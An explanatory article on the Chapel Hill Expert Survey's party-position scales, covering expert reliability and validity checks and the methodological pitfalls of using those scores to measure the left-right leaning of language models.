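# Using Chapel Hill Expert Survey Party Positions to Measure the Left-Right Leaning of Language Models

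## Expert surveys, the left-right scale and models that vote

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) is a recurring survey in which political scientists place the parties of their own country on numbered scales. The most general scale runs from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The survey is named after the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and has run since 1999. In the latest wave, 609 experts rated parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, 2025).

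Political scientists use CHES scores to study how parties compete. Researchers have recently begun using the scores to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model which party it would vote for, or which policies it supports, and use the scores to place its answer on a left-right scale. The usefulness of that placement depends first on what the scale measures in parties.

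### Left and right

Most scholars trace the terms "left" and "right" to the Estates General, the assembly that met in France on the eve of the Revolution. Radical democrats sat to the king's left, and supporters of the clergy and the aristocracy sat to his right. The members of each group sat together by choice, but Cochrane (2012), in *Left and Right*, points out that which side they took was an accident. If the king had sat at the other end of the room, the two terms would now have opposite meanings.

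A position on the line therefore exists only in relation to other positions. Cochrane imagines two observers of American politics who have the same information, share an understanding of left and right, and agree that the Republicans are to the right of the Democrats. The observer with a wide frame of reference calls both parties right-wing and close together, while the one with a narrower frame places them on opposite sides of the center with a large gap between them.

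Logic does not determine which opinions belong on the left and which on the right. Support for peaceful internationalism does not entail support for a larger welfare state, yet parties of the left have tended to combine them. Scholars work out what "left" and "right" mean from what people on each side believe, and they still dispute the result. The LSE blog post *Why views on inequality define the left right divide* (2023) presents the case for attitudes to inequality as the core of the divide, partly on the grounds that Western Europe's far-right parties often hold economic views that are not especially far to the right.

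Despite these doubts, people still use the left-right scale because they find it useful. A party takes positions on dozens of subjects, and few voters could list them. Lee, Santoso and Stevenson (2026), in *Heuristic Inference and the Left-Right*, treat left-right as a broad, shared summary that politicians and commentators use to describe politics and voters use to follow it. The scale also lets researchers compare parties across many countries using one number per party.

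### Economic and cultural conflict

A single left-right score can also leave out a lot, because most scholars of European politics now work with at least two lines of conflict. CHES has a scale for each. The economic left-right scale covers taxes, welfare, regulation and the state's role in the economy. The GAL-TAN scale covers social and cultural questions, and runs from green, alternative and libertarian (0) to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist (10). In *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025) link the economic line to the old conflict between workers and owners. The cultural line emerged from the 1970s onward, shaped first by new social movements and later by radical right parties.

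A single left-right axis can hide large differences between parties. In the Netherlands in 2019, the social-liberal party D66 and the Christian party CU had nearly the same position on the general left-right scale but were far apart on the cultural scale. Both were in the governing coalition that year. Someone who looked only at the general scale would expect little friction between them and would struggle to explain why the coalition agreement took euthanasia off the agenda. In Portugal, a single axis describes the parties fairly well because most of them fall close to a diagonal line from economically left and culturally liberal to economically right and culturally conservative.

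Koedam and colleagues put a number on this difference, the effective dimensionality (ED) of a party system. It depends on the correlation *r* between parties' economic and cultural positions. With two axes, the formula works out as:

ED = ((1 + r)/2)^(−(1 + r)/2) × ((1 − r)/2)^(−(1 − r)/2)

ED equals 2 when the two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so both axes are necessary, and 1 when they correlate perfectly, so either axis is enough. Between these extremes, ED falls slowly as the correlation rises. It is still about 1.65 at a correlation of 0.6, which most social scientists would call strong.

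The direction of the correlation matters as well as its size, because "left" implies different cultural positions in different countries. Using expert ratings from 2002, *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2006) found that Western parties of the economic left mostly stood on the GAL side, while those in post-communist countries were more often on the TAN side. The paper attributes this difference to communism, which had combined economic equality with the suppression of dissent and alternative lifestyles. Parties that spoke for people who lost out in the transition defended both equality and traditional authority, while parties that wanted to break fully with communism rejected both.

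Lachat's *Two dimensions in one* suggests that experts can still give parties a single left-right score because the score reflects different issues at each end of the scale. Parties on the left differ from one another mainly on economics, and parties on the right mainly on culture. If that is correct, a step from 2 to 3 on the general scale is largely economic, and a step from 7 to 8 is largely cultural. A researcher who reports that one language model sits one point further left than another would need to know where on the scale the difference falls.

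### How researchers place parties

Researchers cannot observe a party's position directly, so they have to estimate it. The first attempts, in the 1970s, relied on what citizens or politicians thought of the parties, according to Da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021). Expert surveys and the coding of party manifestos came later.

In an expert survey, researchers send the same questionnaire to specialists on each country and average their answers. Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys*, argue that the method costs relatively little and does not require any particular kind of document to be available in every country. An expert can draw on speeches, manifestos, votes and press reports. Researchers can also define a scale in advance and ask about it directly.

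Manifesto coding starts from a party's own words. Coders divide an election manifesto into quasi-sentences, short units that each make one point, then assign each unit to a category and count them. Suppose that 6 per cent of a manifesto speaks favourably of European integration and 2 per cent unfavourably. One common measure divides the favourable share by the sum of both, which gives 0.75. Another subtracts the unfavourable share from the favourable one, which gives 4 percentage points. A party that devotes only 0.6 and 0.2 per cent to the subject gets the same ratio but a difference of just 0.4 points. The researcher chooses the formula, and that choice greatly affects the score of a party that barely mentions Europe.

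Voters' perceptions come from opinion polls in which ordinary respondents place the parties, and often themselves, on a left-right line. This makes it easy to compare voters with the parties they support, but it is hard to know what respondents have in mind. In their opening chapter, *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties*, Lee and her co-authors note that many scholars doubt whether most voters can map policy debates onto the scale. Voters may rely on other cues, such as which parties cooperate or which social groups back each party. In *A Common Two-Dimensional Structure*, Delespaul (2025) similarly questions whether the economic and cultural axes that organise party competition also organise voters' opinions.

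Researchers feed parties' recorded parliamentary votes into a statistical procedure that places parties close together if they vote alike and far apart if they do not. The procedure does not label the axes, so researchers have to look at where the parties fall and decide whether an axis represents economics, culture or something else. In an expert survey, researchers define the axis before experts score the parties.

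A newer source of party positions is the voting advice application, an online questionnaire of policy statements that matches a user's answers to those of the parties. Its makers typically determine each party's position on each statement from a mix of party documents and expert judgement. These questionnaires are relevant here mostly because a language model can also fill them in.

### Reliability, validity and ground truth

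One way to judge these methods is by their reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. For CHES, the repeated measurements are the scores that different experts give the same party. If those scores vary widely, their average is a poor summary.

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to capture. A written test on road signs may produce very consistent marks and still be a poor measure of whether someone can park a car. Experts could likewise agree with one another and still be wrong, for instance if they share a professional prejudice about a party. Adding experts would reduce the random error in the average but not the error from a shared prejudice. Hooghe and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of a measure's validity. The usual check is to compare it with measures of the same thing made in a different way.

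Ground truth means values taken as correct, against which another measurement is scored. Party positions can't be checked by a direct count, as guesses at the number of sweets in a jar can. Lee and her co-authors argue that a party's "true" left-right position is whatever political elites collectively take it to be at the time. On that view, the average judgement of well-informed specialists comes close to that position, which is a fair reason to treat CHES scores as ground truth for parties. This ground truth therefore rests on agreement among people about an organisation they have watched for years.

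### A vote without a key

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests.

A virtual election is a prompt that asks a language model to vote for a candidate or party. Ricciuti (2025), *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, uses a simple version. The prompt describes the next election in a named country, set "in a virtual world", and the model must reply with the name of one of two candidates in a fixed format. Ricciuti put each question to each model 100 times and swapped the order of the names in half of the runs, since a model may favour whichever name comes first. Some models refused to answer, and he counted the refusals separately.

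A model asked to vote replies with only a name. Ricciuti's pairs include Marcel Ciolacu and Florin Cîțu in Romania, and Paul Magnette and Bart De Wever in Belgium. A reader who does not follow politics in those countries cannot tell from the name whether the model chose the left or the right, so the position of each candidate or party has to come from somewhere other than the reply. Ricciuti assigned the labels "left" and "right" himself, without citing an outside source. Such labels also ignore distance, so a choice between a moderate social democrat and a moderate conservative counts the same as a choice between two candidates from opposite extremes. CHES can replace the labels with scores that country specialists gave parties for purposes unrelated to language models.

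Even a good key does not solve the larger problem. A CHES score summarises what experts know about the stance of a party's leadership, which gives speeches, publishes a manifesto, instructs its members of parliament how to vote and sometimes governs. The leadership has every reason to make its position known. A language model has no leadership, manifesto or record in office, and its votes exist only because a researcher asked for them. Ricciuti acknowledges that the request may change the result, since asking a model to vote probably steers it towards answering as a person would. Cochrane argues that positions on the left-right line exist only in relation to others. If so, it is unclear which others a model should be compared with, because it belongs to no party system and answers questions about all of them.

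The central question is therefore whether a scale built for parties can validly measure a model. This is easily confused with whether models know where parties stand. Rovny and colleagues observe that researchers who use language models to estimate party positions rely on CHES as the standard benchmark. Comparing those estimates with CHES is straightforward because the survey contains a score for each party, but it has no score for the model itself.

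### From an answer to a score

Researchers can turn a model's answers into a left-right score in three ways. The simplest is to average the positions of the parties the model votes for, weighted by how often it chooses each one. If a model votes 80 times out of 100 for a party at 3.5 on the general left-right scale and 20 times for a party at 7, its score is 4.2. This average can mislead, because a model that splits its votes evenly between parties at 2 and 8 gets the same score as a model that always votes for a centrist party at 5.

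Another method infers a model's leaning from the parties it agrees with. The researcher gives the model policy statements from voting advice applications, compares its answers with those of the parties, and uses CHES scores to group the parties into left, centre and right. The cut-off points for these groups vary. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), a study of political worldviews in language models, counts parties below 4 as left and those from 4 to 6 as centre. Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*, an opinion poll report, uses a narrower centre, from 4.5 to 5.5. A party at 4.3 is therefore centrist in the first study and left-wing in the second, so the choice of cut-offs can change how a model that agrees with that party is classified.

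The remaining route is projection, which starts from parliamentary votes. The researcher takes motions on which real parties have voted and fits a formula that predicts each party's CHES score from its votes. In its simplest form the formula is

score = a + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + bₖvₖ

where each *v* is +1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against, and the weights *a* and *b* are those that best reproduce the experts' scores. The model then votes on the same motions, and the formula turns its votes into coordinates. Projection can place a model on the economic and cultural axes separately, and it does not require the model to name a party. It does assume that the link between votes and ideology among parties also holds for a model, even though party votes reflect discipline and bargaining as well as conviction, and a model answering a prompt has no whip to obey and no coalition partner to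 keep.

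## How the survey turns expert judgements into party scores

Every method of placing a language model on a CHES scale starts with a table of party scores. The meaning of a score depends on who answered, what they were asked and how the survey team combined their answers.

### Experts and parties

CHES recruits political scientists who specialise in political parties and European integration. In the 2024 wave, 609 experts rated 279 parties, an average of about 20 experts and nine parties per country. Rovny and colleagues surveyed experts on Western EU members and non-EU countries from 10 October to 20 November 2024, and experts on the EU's eastern members from 1 November to 17 December. They covered Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Luxembourg, where too few experts replied.

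Many of the experts the team contacts do not take part. In the previous regular wave, the team contacted 1,803 experts and received 421 completed surveys, a response rate of 23.3 per cent, according to the codebook by Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues (2020), *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*. If the experts who reply see parties differently from those who do not, the averages will be skewed, and readers cannot detect this from the published scores.

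The number of replies also varies by country. In 2019 only two experts completed the survey for Luxembourg, two for Cyprus and five for Iceland. The team published those scores with a warning in the codebook, but has since been stricter and left Luxembourg out in 2024.

A party qualifies for the survey if it won at least 3 per cent of the vote in the last national election, or if it elected at least one member to the national parliament or the European Parliament. Some very small parties qualify under the second condition. The 2019 list for Germany includes the Pirate Party and an animal protection party, neither of which had seats in the Bundestag at the time.

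Parties that form between waves have no score until the next one. For example, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had no CHES score for the Dutch party JA21 and estimated its position from its votes. The European survey rates parties, not individual politicians, so if a model votes for a named candidate, the researcher has to assume that the candidate shares the party's position.

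Experts rate the position of a party's leadership in a particular year. The codebook's questions on European integration mention the leadership, while its left-right questions refer only to "the party". Rovny and colleagues, however, describe the whole 2024 survey as placing party leadership. The distinction between the leadership and the party matters when a party is split. In a separate CHES question, experts rate how divided the party is on a subject, from 0 (completely united) to 10 (extremely divided).

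The survey also asks about a specific year. Experts in the 2019 wave answered between February and May 2020 and had to recall party positions from 2019. Their scores don't reflect what a party did later, so a study that uses them to interpret a vote in a 2024 election assumes that the party has not moved since 2019.

### The three ideology questions

The 2019 codebook describes the three scales as follows, with 5 as the centre of each.

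| Scale | What experts rate | Low end (0) | High end (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General left-right | "position of the party in 2019 in terms of its overall ideological stance" | Extreme left | Extreme right |
| Economic left-right | "its ideological stance on economic issues" | Extreme left; parties on this side "want government to play an active role in the economy" | Extreme right; parties on this side "want a reduced role for government" |
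| GAL-TAN | "their views on social and cultural values" | Libertarian/postmaterialist; these parties "favor expanded personal freedoms" | Traditional/authoritarian; these parties favour "order, tradition, and stability" |

Pew Research Center gives the same endpoints and midpoint for the general item in the 2024 wave.

The general item does not define left or right. Each expert decides which subjects count and how much weight to give them, so two experts who agree on every fact about a party can still give it different scores. The economic item, by contrast, lists the kinds of issue to consider, including privatisation and government spending.

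The GAL-TAN item gives abortion rights, divorce and same-sex marriage as examples. It does not mention the environment, immigration or the nation, even though the scale's name contains the words "green" and "nationalist". CHES has separate questions on environmental protection, immigration policy and nationalism. Users of the data often interpret the scale more broadly than its wording. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe it as covering immigration. Many experts probably also have immigration in mind when they answer.

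The wording has also changed over time. *Validating Wordscores* (2017), a test of a computer method for scoring political texts, reproduces the GAL-TAN item for 2002 and 2010, which concerns a party's stance on "democratic freedoms and rights" and does not mention social and cultural values. If a party's score changed between 2010 and 2019, the party may have changed its views, or experts may have answered a slightly different question.

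On economic and cultural issues, CHES asks experts to rate each party's position, how important the subject is in the party's public stance, how divided the party is over it and how blurry its position is. A party that avoids talking about taxes still gets an economic score, but users can tell from the blurriness rating not to rely on it too heavily.

The narrower policy questions can be useful for the same reason. They cover subjects such as redistribution, deregulation, the choice between better public services and lower taxes, and the choice between civil liberties and tough measures against crime. To measure a model's position on immigration, a researcher could compare its answers with parties' scores on the immigration question, which would be more direct than using GAL-TAN.

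### From ten answers to one score

Suppose ten experts place an invented party on the general left-right scale and answer 6, 7, 7, 8, 6, 7, 5, 8, 7 and 7. Their answers add up to 68, so the published table would show the mean, 6.8.

The standard deviation measures how far the answers spread around the mean:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here *xᵢ* is each expert's answer, *x̄* is the mean and *n* is the number of experts. The squared distances from 6.8 add up to 7.6. Dividing by 9 gives 0.844, and the square root of that is 0.92. A typical expert was therefore a little less than one point away from the mean.

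The standard error measures something else, the uncertainty of the mean itself. A different group of ten experts would probably have produced a slightly different average, and the standard error estimates how different:

SE = s / √n = 0.92 / √10 = 0.29

With so few experts, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.1 to 7.5, which is wide enough to affect how researchers classify parties. A party with a mean of 5.4 and the same standard error would count as centrist under the 5.5 cut-off that Pew Research Center uses, but another panel of experts could easily have put it on the right.

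The standard error falls slowly as the number of experts increases. With 20 experts and the same spread of answers, it would fall from 0.29 to 0.21. With only two experts, as in Cyprus in 2019, it can be very large. If one answered 6 and the other 8, the mean would be 7 and the standard error would be 1 point.

The mean is also sensitive to a single unusual answer. If the expert who chose 5 had misread the scale and chosen 0, the mean would fall from 6.8 to 6.3. The median, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted, would stay at 7.

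All of these figures rest on the assumption that a 7 means the same thing to every expert. Researchers check this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented parties that all experts rate.

The team publishes two files for the 2019 wave, one with the mean for each party and question and the other with the individual experts' answers. According to the codebook, the first file includes standard deviations for the economic and GAL-TAN scales, but not for general left-right. A researcher who places a model on the general scale therefore needs the second file to find out how much the experts disagreed. A study also needs to state which version of the data it used, because the published means can change after release. The third version of the 2019 data, for example, corrected the GAL-TAN score of the Flemish Christian Democrats.

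### Seven waves since 1999

CHES ran its regular European survey in 1999, 2002, 2006, 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2024. The first wave covered 14 Western European countries. By 2006 the survey covered 24 countries that were in the EU or hoped to join it, and by 2019 it covered 32. The number of parties grew from 143 in 1999 to 277 in 2019, according to Princeton University's data catalogue entry *Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES)*. The 2024 wave covered 279 parties in 31 countries.

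According to the Chapel Hill Expert Survey's website, all the European waves up to 2019 included questions on parties' general, economic and social left-right positions. Other questions are added or dropped in response to events. The immigration question dates from 2006, and in 2024 experts rated parties for the first time on their support for an independent judiciary and limits on executive power.

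The team has also run surveys outside the regular series. In spring 2023, 217 political scientists rated 274 parties on policies related to Russia's war against Ukraine. A Latin American survey, launched in 2020, covers 112 parties in twelve countries and gives positions for presidents as well.

### One party on different scales

The scores of radical-right parties depend heavily on the choice of scale. On the general left-right scale, their scores are similar. Pew Research Center (2025) lists 2019 scores of 9.2 for Alternative for Germany (AfD), 9.7 for Spain's Vox and 9.8 for France's National Rally (Rassemblement National), the furthest right of the three.

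Their economic positions are much less alike. Rovny and colleagues find that National Rally takes "vaguely center-left" economic positions in the 2024 data, while Vox and the AfD are economically right-wing. This puts the French party furthest left of the three on the economic scale, although it is furthest right on the other scale. The comparison uses two waves five years apart, but change over that period is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

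The differences shrink again on the cultural scale, where radical right parties as a group sit at the far TAN end. Chen and colleagues show Vox at the extreme right and TAN corner of their map of Spanish parties. National Rally's general score of 9.8 must therefore reflect its cultural positions much more than its economic ones. This fits Lachat's suggestion that general scores at the right-hand end of the scale mostly reflect cultural issues.

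CHES sorts parties into families, such as the radical right, Greens, Liberals and Christian Democrats, separately from these scores. According to the codebook of its Ukraine survey (Chapel Hill Expert Survey, 2023), it began with other scholars' classifications and checks them against parties' international memberships and self-descriptions. Rovny and colleagues accept that the "rightness" of the radical right family is questionable, and that its position on the TAN side is much clearer.

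The family is also divided in Central and Eastern Europe. Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) lean to the economic left, while Poland's Konfederacja combines extreme cultural conservatism with free-market economics. A model that chose PiS in one virtual election and Konfederacja in the next would stay within the family but move from the economic left to the economic right.

Rovny and colleagues argue that this economic spread has grown. In their chart for Western Europe, which gives more weight to parties with more votes, the scores move further apart from 2002 onwards. However, none of their variance ratio tests, which check whether one set of scores is more spread out than another, gave a significant result. The parties were clearly far apart in 2024, but the evidence that the spread has grown is weaker.

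A party can also combine the two dimensions in the opposite way. Rovny and colleagues describe Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which split from an established left party, as a far-left party with far-right positions on culture. An expert who gives it one general score must decide which dimension matters more, and the general item doesn't specify how. If experts decide differently, their mean score could fall near the centre even though the party is not centrist on either dimension.

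A party's economic score is also a poor guide to its view of the European Union. Experts rate each party's support for European integration from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). Across all parties, the correlation between that rating and economic left-right position has weakened since 2002 and was effectively zero by 2024. A model that votes for economically left-wing parties could be choosing supporters or opponents of the EU, and its economic score would not show which.

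Immigration is now a better guide to positions on European integration, with a correlation that rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.51 in 2019 and 0.53 in 2024. Support for courts and limits on executive power also correlates with support for integration, at 0.73 in the East and 0.55 in the West. Radical right parties resemble one another more on these institutional questions than on economics.

The same problem arises with non-radical parties. Chen and colleagues place the Dutch parties D66 and Volt at roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale and around 1 to 2 on GAL-TAN. A model that always voted for D66 would score as centrist on economics and strongly libertarian on culture. Researchers could cite D66's CHES scores to call that model either moderate or far from the centre.

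## How far experts agree with one another and with other measures

Researchers who use a party's CHES score as a fixed reference rely on experts who rarely all give the party the same number. The score is useful if those experts mostly agree and other measures of the party's position give similar results.

### Why an average is more reliable than one expert

Marks and Steenbergen (2007), in *Evaluating Expert Judgements*, responded to doubts about expert surveys by testing their own with methods from psychometrics, the theory of measurement in psychology. The basic psychometric model splits each answer into two parts:

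answer = true position + error

One expert may place a party too far left and another too far right, so their errors partly cancel out in the average. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between parties. For an average of *n* experts it is:

reliability = T / (T + E/n)

Here *T* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the parties' true positions, and *E* is the variance of a single expert's errors. If *T* is 4 and *E* is 1, one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.80, and the average of ten experts' scores has a reliability of 0.98.

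Hooghe and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.97 for Western parties' positions on European integration in 2002. They used factor analysis, which looks for a common quantity behind several measures of the same thing. The estimate does not apply to the left-right scales.

The formula assumes that experts make independent errors. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, object that a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what experts think, which may differ from where the party stands. If 100 experts spread their answers evenly from 0 to 10, their mean would be about 5 with a standard error of only 0.3, even though they have no common view of the party.

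The evidence suggests that agreement among experts matters more than the number of experts for how closely CHES scores match politicians' own placements. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) compared CHES general left-right scores with the positions that parties' own members of parliament (MPs) gave themselves. The number of experts made no significant difference to the gap between the two, but moving from evenly scattered answers to unanimous ones narrowed it by about 0.8 points on a 0–10 scale.

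### How much experts disagree

In the 2002 and 2006 waves, the average standard deviation among experts was about 1 point on general left-right, 1.2 to 1.3 on economic left-right and 1.4 to 1.5 on GAL-TAN, with Hooghe and colleagues' figures converted back to the 0–10 scale. For 2010, *Measuring party positions in Europe* (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for 26 countries that average 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 respectively. Some countries are far from these averages.

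| Country, 2010 | General left-right | Economic left-right | GAL-TAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| France | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Germany | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| Sweden | 0.94 | 1.07 | 2.11 |
| Ireland | 1.00 | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Romania | 1.93 | 1.44 | 1.68 |

Portugal had only six experts and Ireland eight, so their figures are themselves uncertain.

Experts agree most on the general left-right scale, even though it is the only one of the three without instructions on what to consider. This may be because people who follow politics already know a party's general left-right position. An expert can report that the German Social Democrats are centre-left without weighing their tax policy against their views on abortion.

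A standard deviation does not show how much of the agreement could be due to chance. The *Appendix* (2018) to *When Experts Disagree* therefore uses a measure called r_wg, which compares the observed variance with the variance expected if experts did not agree at all:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected without agreement)

An r_wg of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Researchers often treat values above 0.7 as strong and below 0.5 as weak. If experts with no information chose at random among the 11 points, the expected variance would be 10. A typical GAL-TAN standard deviation of 1.5 points gives an r_wg of 0.78, which counts as strong.

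However, experts who know little about a party may favour the middle of the scale rather than pick a number at random. Under that assumption, the expected variance falls to 5.8 and the same answers give an r_wg of 0.61. With this stricter comparison, experts showed no agreement on 10 to 17 per cent of the party and question combinations in the waves from 1999 to 2010. Those combinations include many questions besides ideology, and agreement was especially low on how important a subject is to a party.

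### Parties that divide experts

Hooghe and colleagues found that experts agreed more on large parties, Western parties and parties with extreme positions, but these effects were small. On the general left-right scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in a party's vote share reduced the spread of experts' scores by about 0.12 points. All the predictors together explained only 11 per cent of the differences in spread between parties, so a researcher cannot judge the quality of a score from the party's size and region alone.

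The result for extreme parties is also partly arithmetic. Experts who place a party near 10 have little room to differ on one side.

Ecker and colleagues found that a party's age made no significant difference to the gap between experts and MPs, even though experts have had less time to observe new parties. Internal division and vagueness may matter more. Experts disagreed more about a party's position on European integration when the party was divided over it. Rovny and colleagues suggest that radical right parties may keep their economic positions vague on purpose, which could help explain their widely scattered economic placements.

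Experts may find a party easy to place on one scale and very hard to place on another. They easily placed Germany's Die Linke on general left-right and redistribution, but had practically no agreement about its position on GAL-TAN, multiculturalism or the environment. If a language model favoured Die Linke, a researcher could say with some confidence that it had chosen a left-wing party, but could say much less about that party's cultural position.

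### What an average hides

Two parties can have the same mean score even when experts agree less about one of them. *Assessing the Measurement of Policy Positions in Expert Surveys* (Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin, 2015) gives the example of Slovenia's DeSUS and Portugal's Socialist Party (PS), which had identical scores on the general left-right scale. Experts largely agreed about the PS but had trouble placing DeSUS.

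The French Front National, now National Rally, is a more serious case. Its mean economic left-right score was centre-right, close to that of Poland's Civic Platform. Polish experts agreed on Civic Platform's position, but French experts were split over the Front National, with most placing it around 2 to 3 or 8 to 10 and very few near the mean. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that such a split can arise because some experts see a far-right party's economic programme as right-wing, while others notice its support for subsidies and state intervention. The party's centre-left economic score in 2024 could hide a similar split.

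Experts' errors also pull the mean towards the centre for parties near the ends of the scale. An expert who is unsure about a party whose true position is 9.5 can place it at most half a point too far right, but many points too far left.

Lindstädt and colleagues measured the effect by simulating panels of 5 to 20 experts rating 100 invented parties with known positions. The mean was biased at every panel size, while the median recovered the true positions almost perfectly. In a second simulation, some experts reversed the positions of certain extreme parties, seeing a party at 8 as a party at 2. The mean, median and mode (the most common answer) were then all biased, but the mean did worst.

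These results depend on the design of the simulated experts. In the real data, Hooghe and colleagues found that party averages designed to limit the influence of outlying answers correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with simple means. The choice of average therefore changes little across a whole dataset, but it can matter for individual parties. When Lindstädt and colleagues replaced the mean with the median or mode, at least two parties swapped places in 20 to 50 per cent of countries, depending on the wave and the scale.

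The choice can also affect a study's conclusions. The same authors repeated an analysis of whether citizens notice when parties change position on Europe. The main effect shrank to 57 per cent of its original size with medians and 41 per cent with modes, and was no longer statistically significant in either case. They do not conclude that the original finding was wrong, because the study's other measure of party positions probably contained errors too.

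### Comparison with voters, politicians and manifestos

Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, argue that agreement among experts is some evidence of validity, though not proof. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, if each member is right more often than wrong and judges independently. Party experts are only partly independent, since they follow the same news and read one another's work.

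Researchers can also check the Chapel Hill positions against other sources, including a separate expert survey that Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver ran in 2003.

| CHES score | Compared with | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General left-right, 2010 | Voters' placements of parties | 0.89 | Bakker and colleagues |
| General left-right, 2006 and 2010 | MPs' placements of themselves | 0.88 | Ecker and colleagues |
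| General left-right, 2010 | Left-right score from manifestos | 0.58 | Bakker and colleagues |
| European integration, 2010 | Voters' placements of parties | 0.75 | Bakker and colleagues |
| Powers of the European Parliament, 2002 | Benoit and Laver's expert survey | 0.87 | Hooghe and colleagues |

The comparison with the other expert survey covers party positions on Europe, so it provides little evidence about the left-right scale. The close match between experts' and MPs' ratings is probably the best evidence for the general left-right scale, because MPs know their parties from the inside and rated themselves without seeing the experts' answers. The match with voters' ratings is less independent evidence, since voters and experts learn about parties from some of the same news reports.

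Manifesto scores agree less closely with CHES, and the agreement varies over time. In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues found correlations between the two ranging from 0.44 for elections between 2005 and 2009 to 0.73 in 2019. The correlation between CHES and voters' placements stayed above 0.7 in every period they could test.

To find the source of the problem, Ecker and colleagues compared both experts and manifestos with MPs. They used the concordance coefficient, which is the correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when two measures differ systematically. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one but have a lower concordance. Experts had a correlation of 0.88 with MPs and a factor of 0.99, giving a concordance of 0.87, so there was almost no systematic difference between them.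 Manifestos had a correlation of 0.63 and a factor of 0.58, giving a concordance of about 0.36.

The manifesto scores made parties at both ends of the spectrum look more moderate than their MPs said they were. When coders misread a sentence in an extreme manifesto, the mistake can mostly only move the party's score towards the centre. Parties also have a reason to sound moderate in their manifestos, because they write them to win votes. The manifesto dataset sometimes uses estimates when a party has no suitable document, and these were about 12 points further from the MPs' positions on a 100-point scale. Part of the gap between manifesto scores and MPs' positions may also come from rescaling, because manifesto scores have no natural endpoints and the researchers had to stretch them to fit that scale.

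CHES is still an imperfect standard. In *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration*, Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2007) judged expert surveys the most accurate source for party positions on European integration, but found that expert surveys and manifestos share some errors. When two measures err in the same direction, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

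The sources also agree much less on changes in party positions than on the positions themselves. In most of the periods that Di Leo and colleagues examined, shifts in CHES scores did not correlate significantly with shifts in manifesto scores or in voters' placements. A study reporting that a language model has followed a party's move to the right between two waves would first need to show that the party moved.

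### Unknown criteria and biased experts

Ian Budge, one of the political scientists behind the manifesto dataset, raised a more basic objection in 2000. Experts may all use the same criteria when they place parties from left to right, he wrote, "But they may not. We do not know." *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) quotes this warning and tests it with anchoring vignettes, which describe three invented parties for experts to place. Only 8 of 735 experts put them in the wrong order. Party scores corrected for differences in how experts used the scale correlated at 0.992 with the original scores.

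This is a good reply for economic left-right, where the question itself lists the criteria. It does not fully answer Budge's concern, which was about the general scale. The correlations with voters and MPs show that experts arrive at much the same positions on that scale as other people, but not which criteria they use. Two experts could both give a party a 7, one because of its tax policy and the other because of its stance on immigration. It is therefore clearer what a model's score refers to on the economic scale than on the general one.

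The second objection is that experts' own politics may bias their placements. According to de la Cerda and colleagues, Curini (2010) found that almost 16 per cent of the experts in Benoit and Laver's survey had ideological biases that affected their placements. In defence of expert surveys, Hooghe and colleagues cite Benoit and Laver's own check for such bias. It found that unsympathetic experts gave significantly more extreme left-right scores than other experts did to only seven of 387 parties in 47 countries.

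These findings are compatible because one is a count of experts and the other is a count of parties. If 16 per cent of a panel place a party one point too far right and the rest are accurate, the mean moves by only 0.16 points. However, all seven parties were populist right or conservative-national, which suggests a pattern rather than chance. The test also compares experts only with one another, so it cannot detect a prejudice they all share.

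For studies of language models, this matters most at the right-hand end of the scale. If experts exaggerate how extreme a radical right party is, a model whose answers oppose the party's positions will appear further from it than it is. Taking the mean of the experts' scores pulls the party towards the centre, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

### Carrying the error forward

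A CHES score is thus an estimate, and a study that uses it as ground truth should include its error in the result. Take the earlier example of a model that scores 4.2, with 80 votes for a party at 3.5 and 20 for a party at 7. If each party score has an independent standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the model's score is:

√(0.8² × 0.3² + 0.2² × 0.3²) = 0.25

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 4.7, so the model could fall on either side of a cut-off at 4 even if it voted the same way every time.

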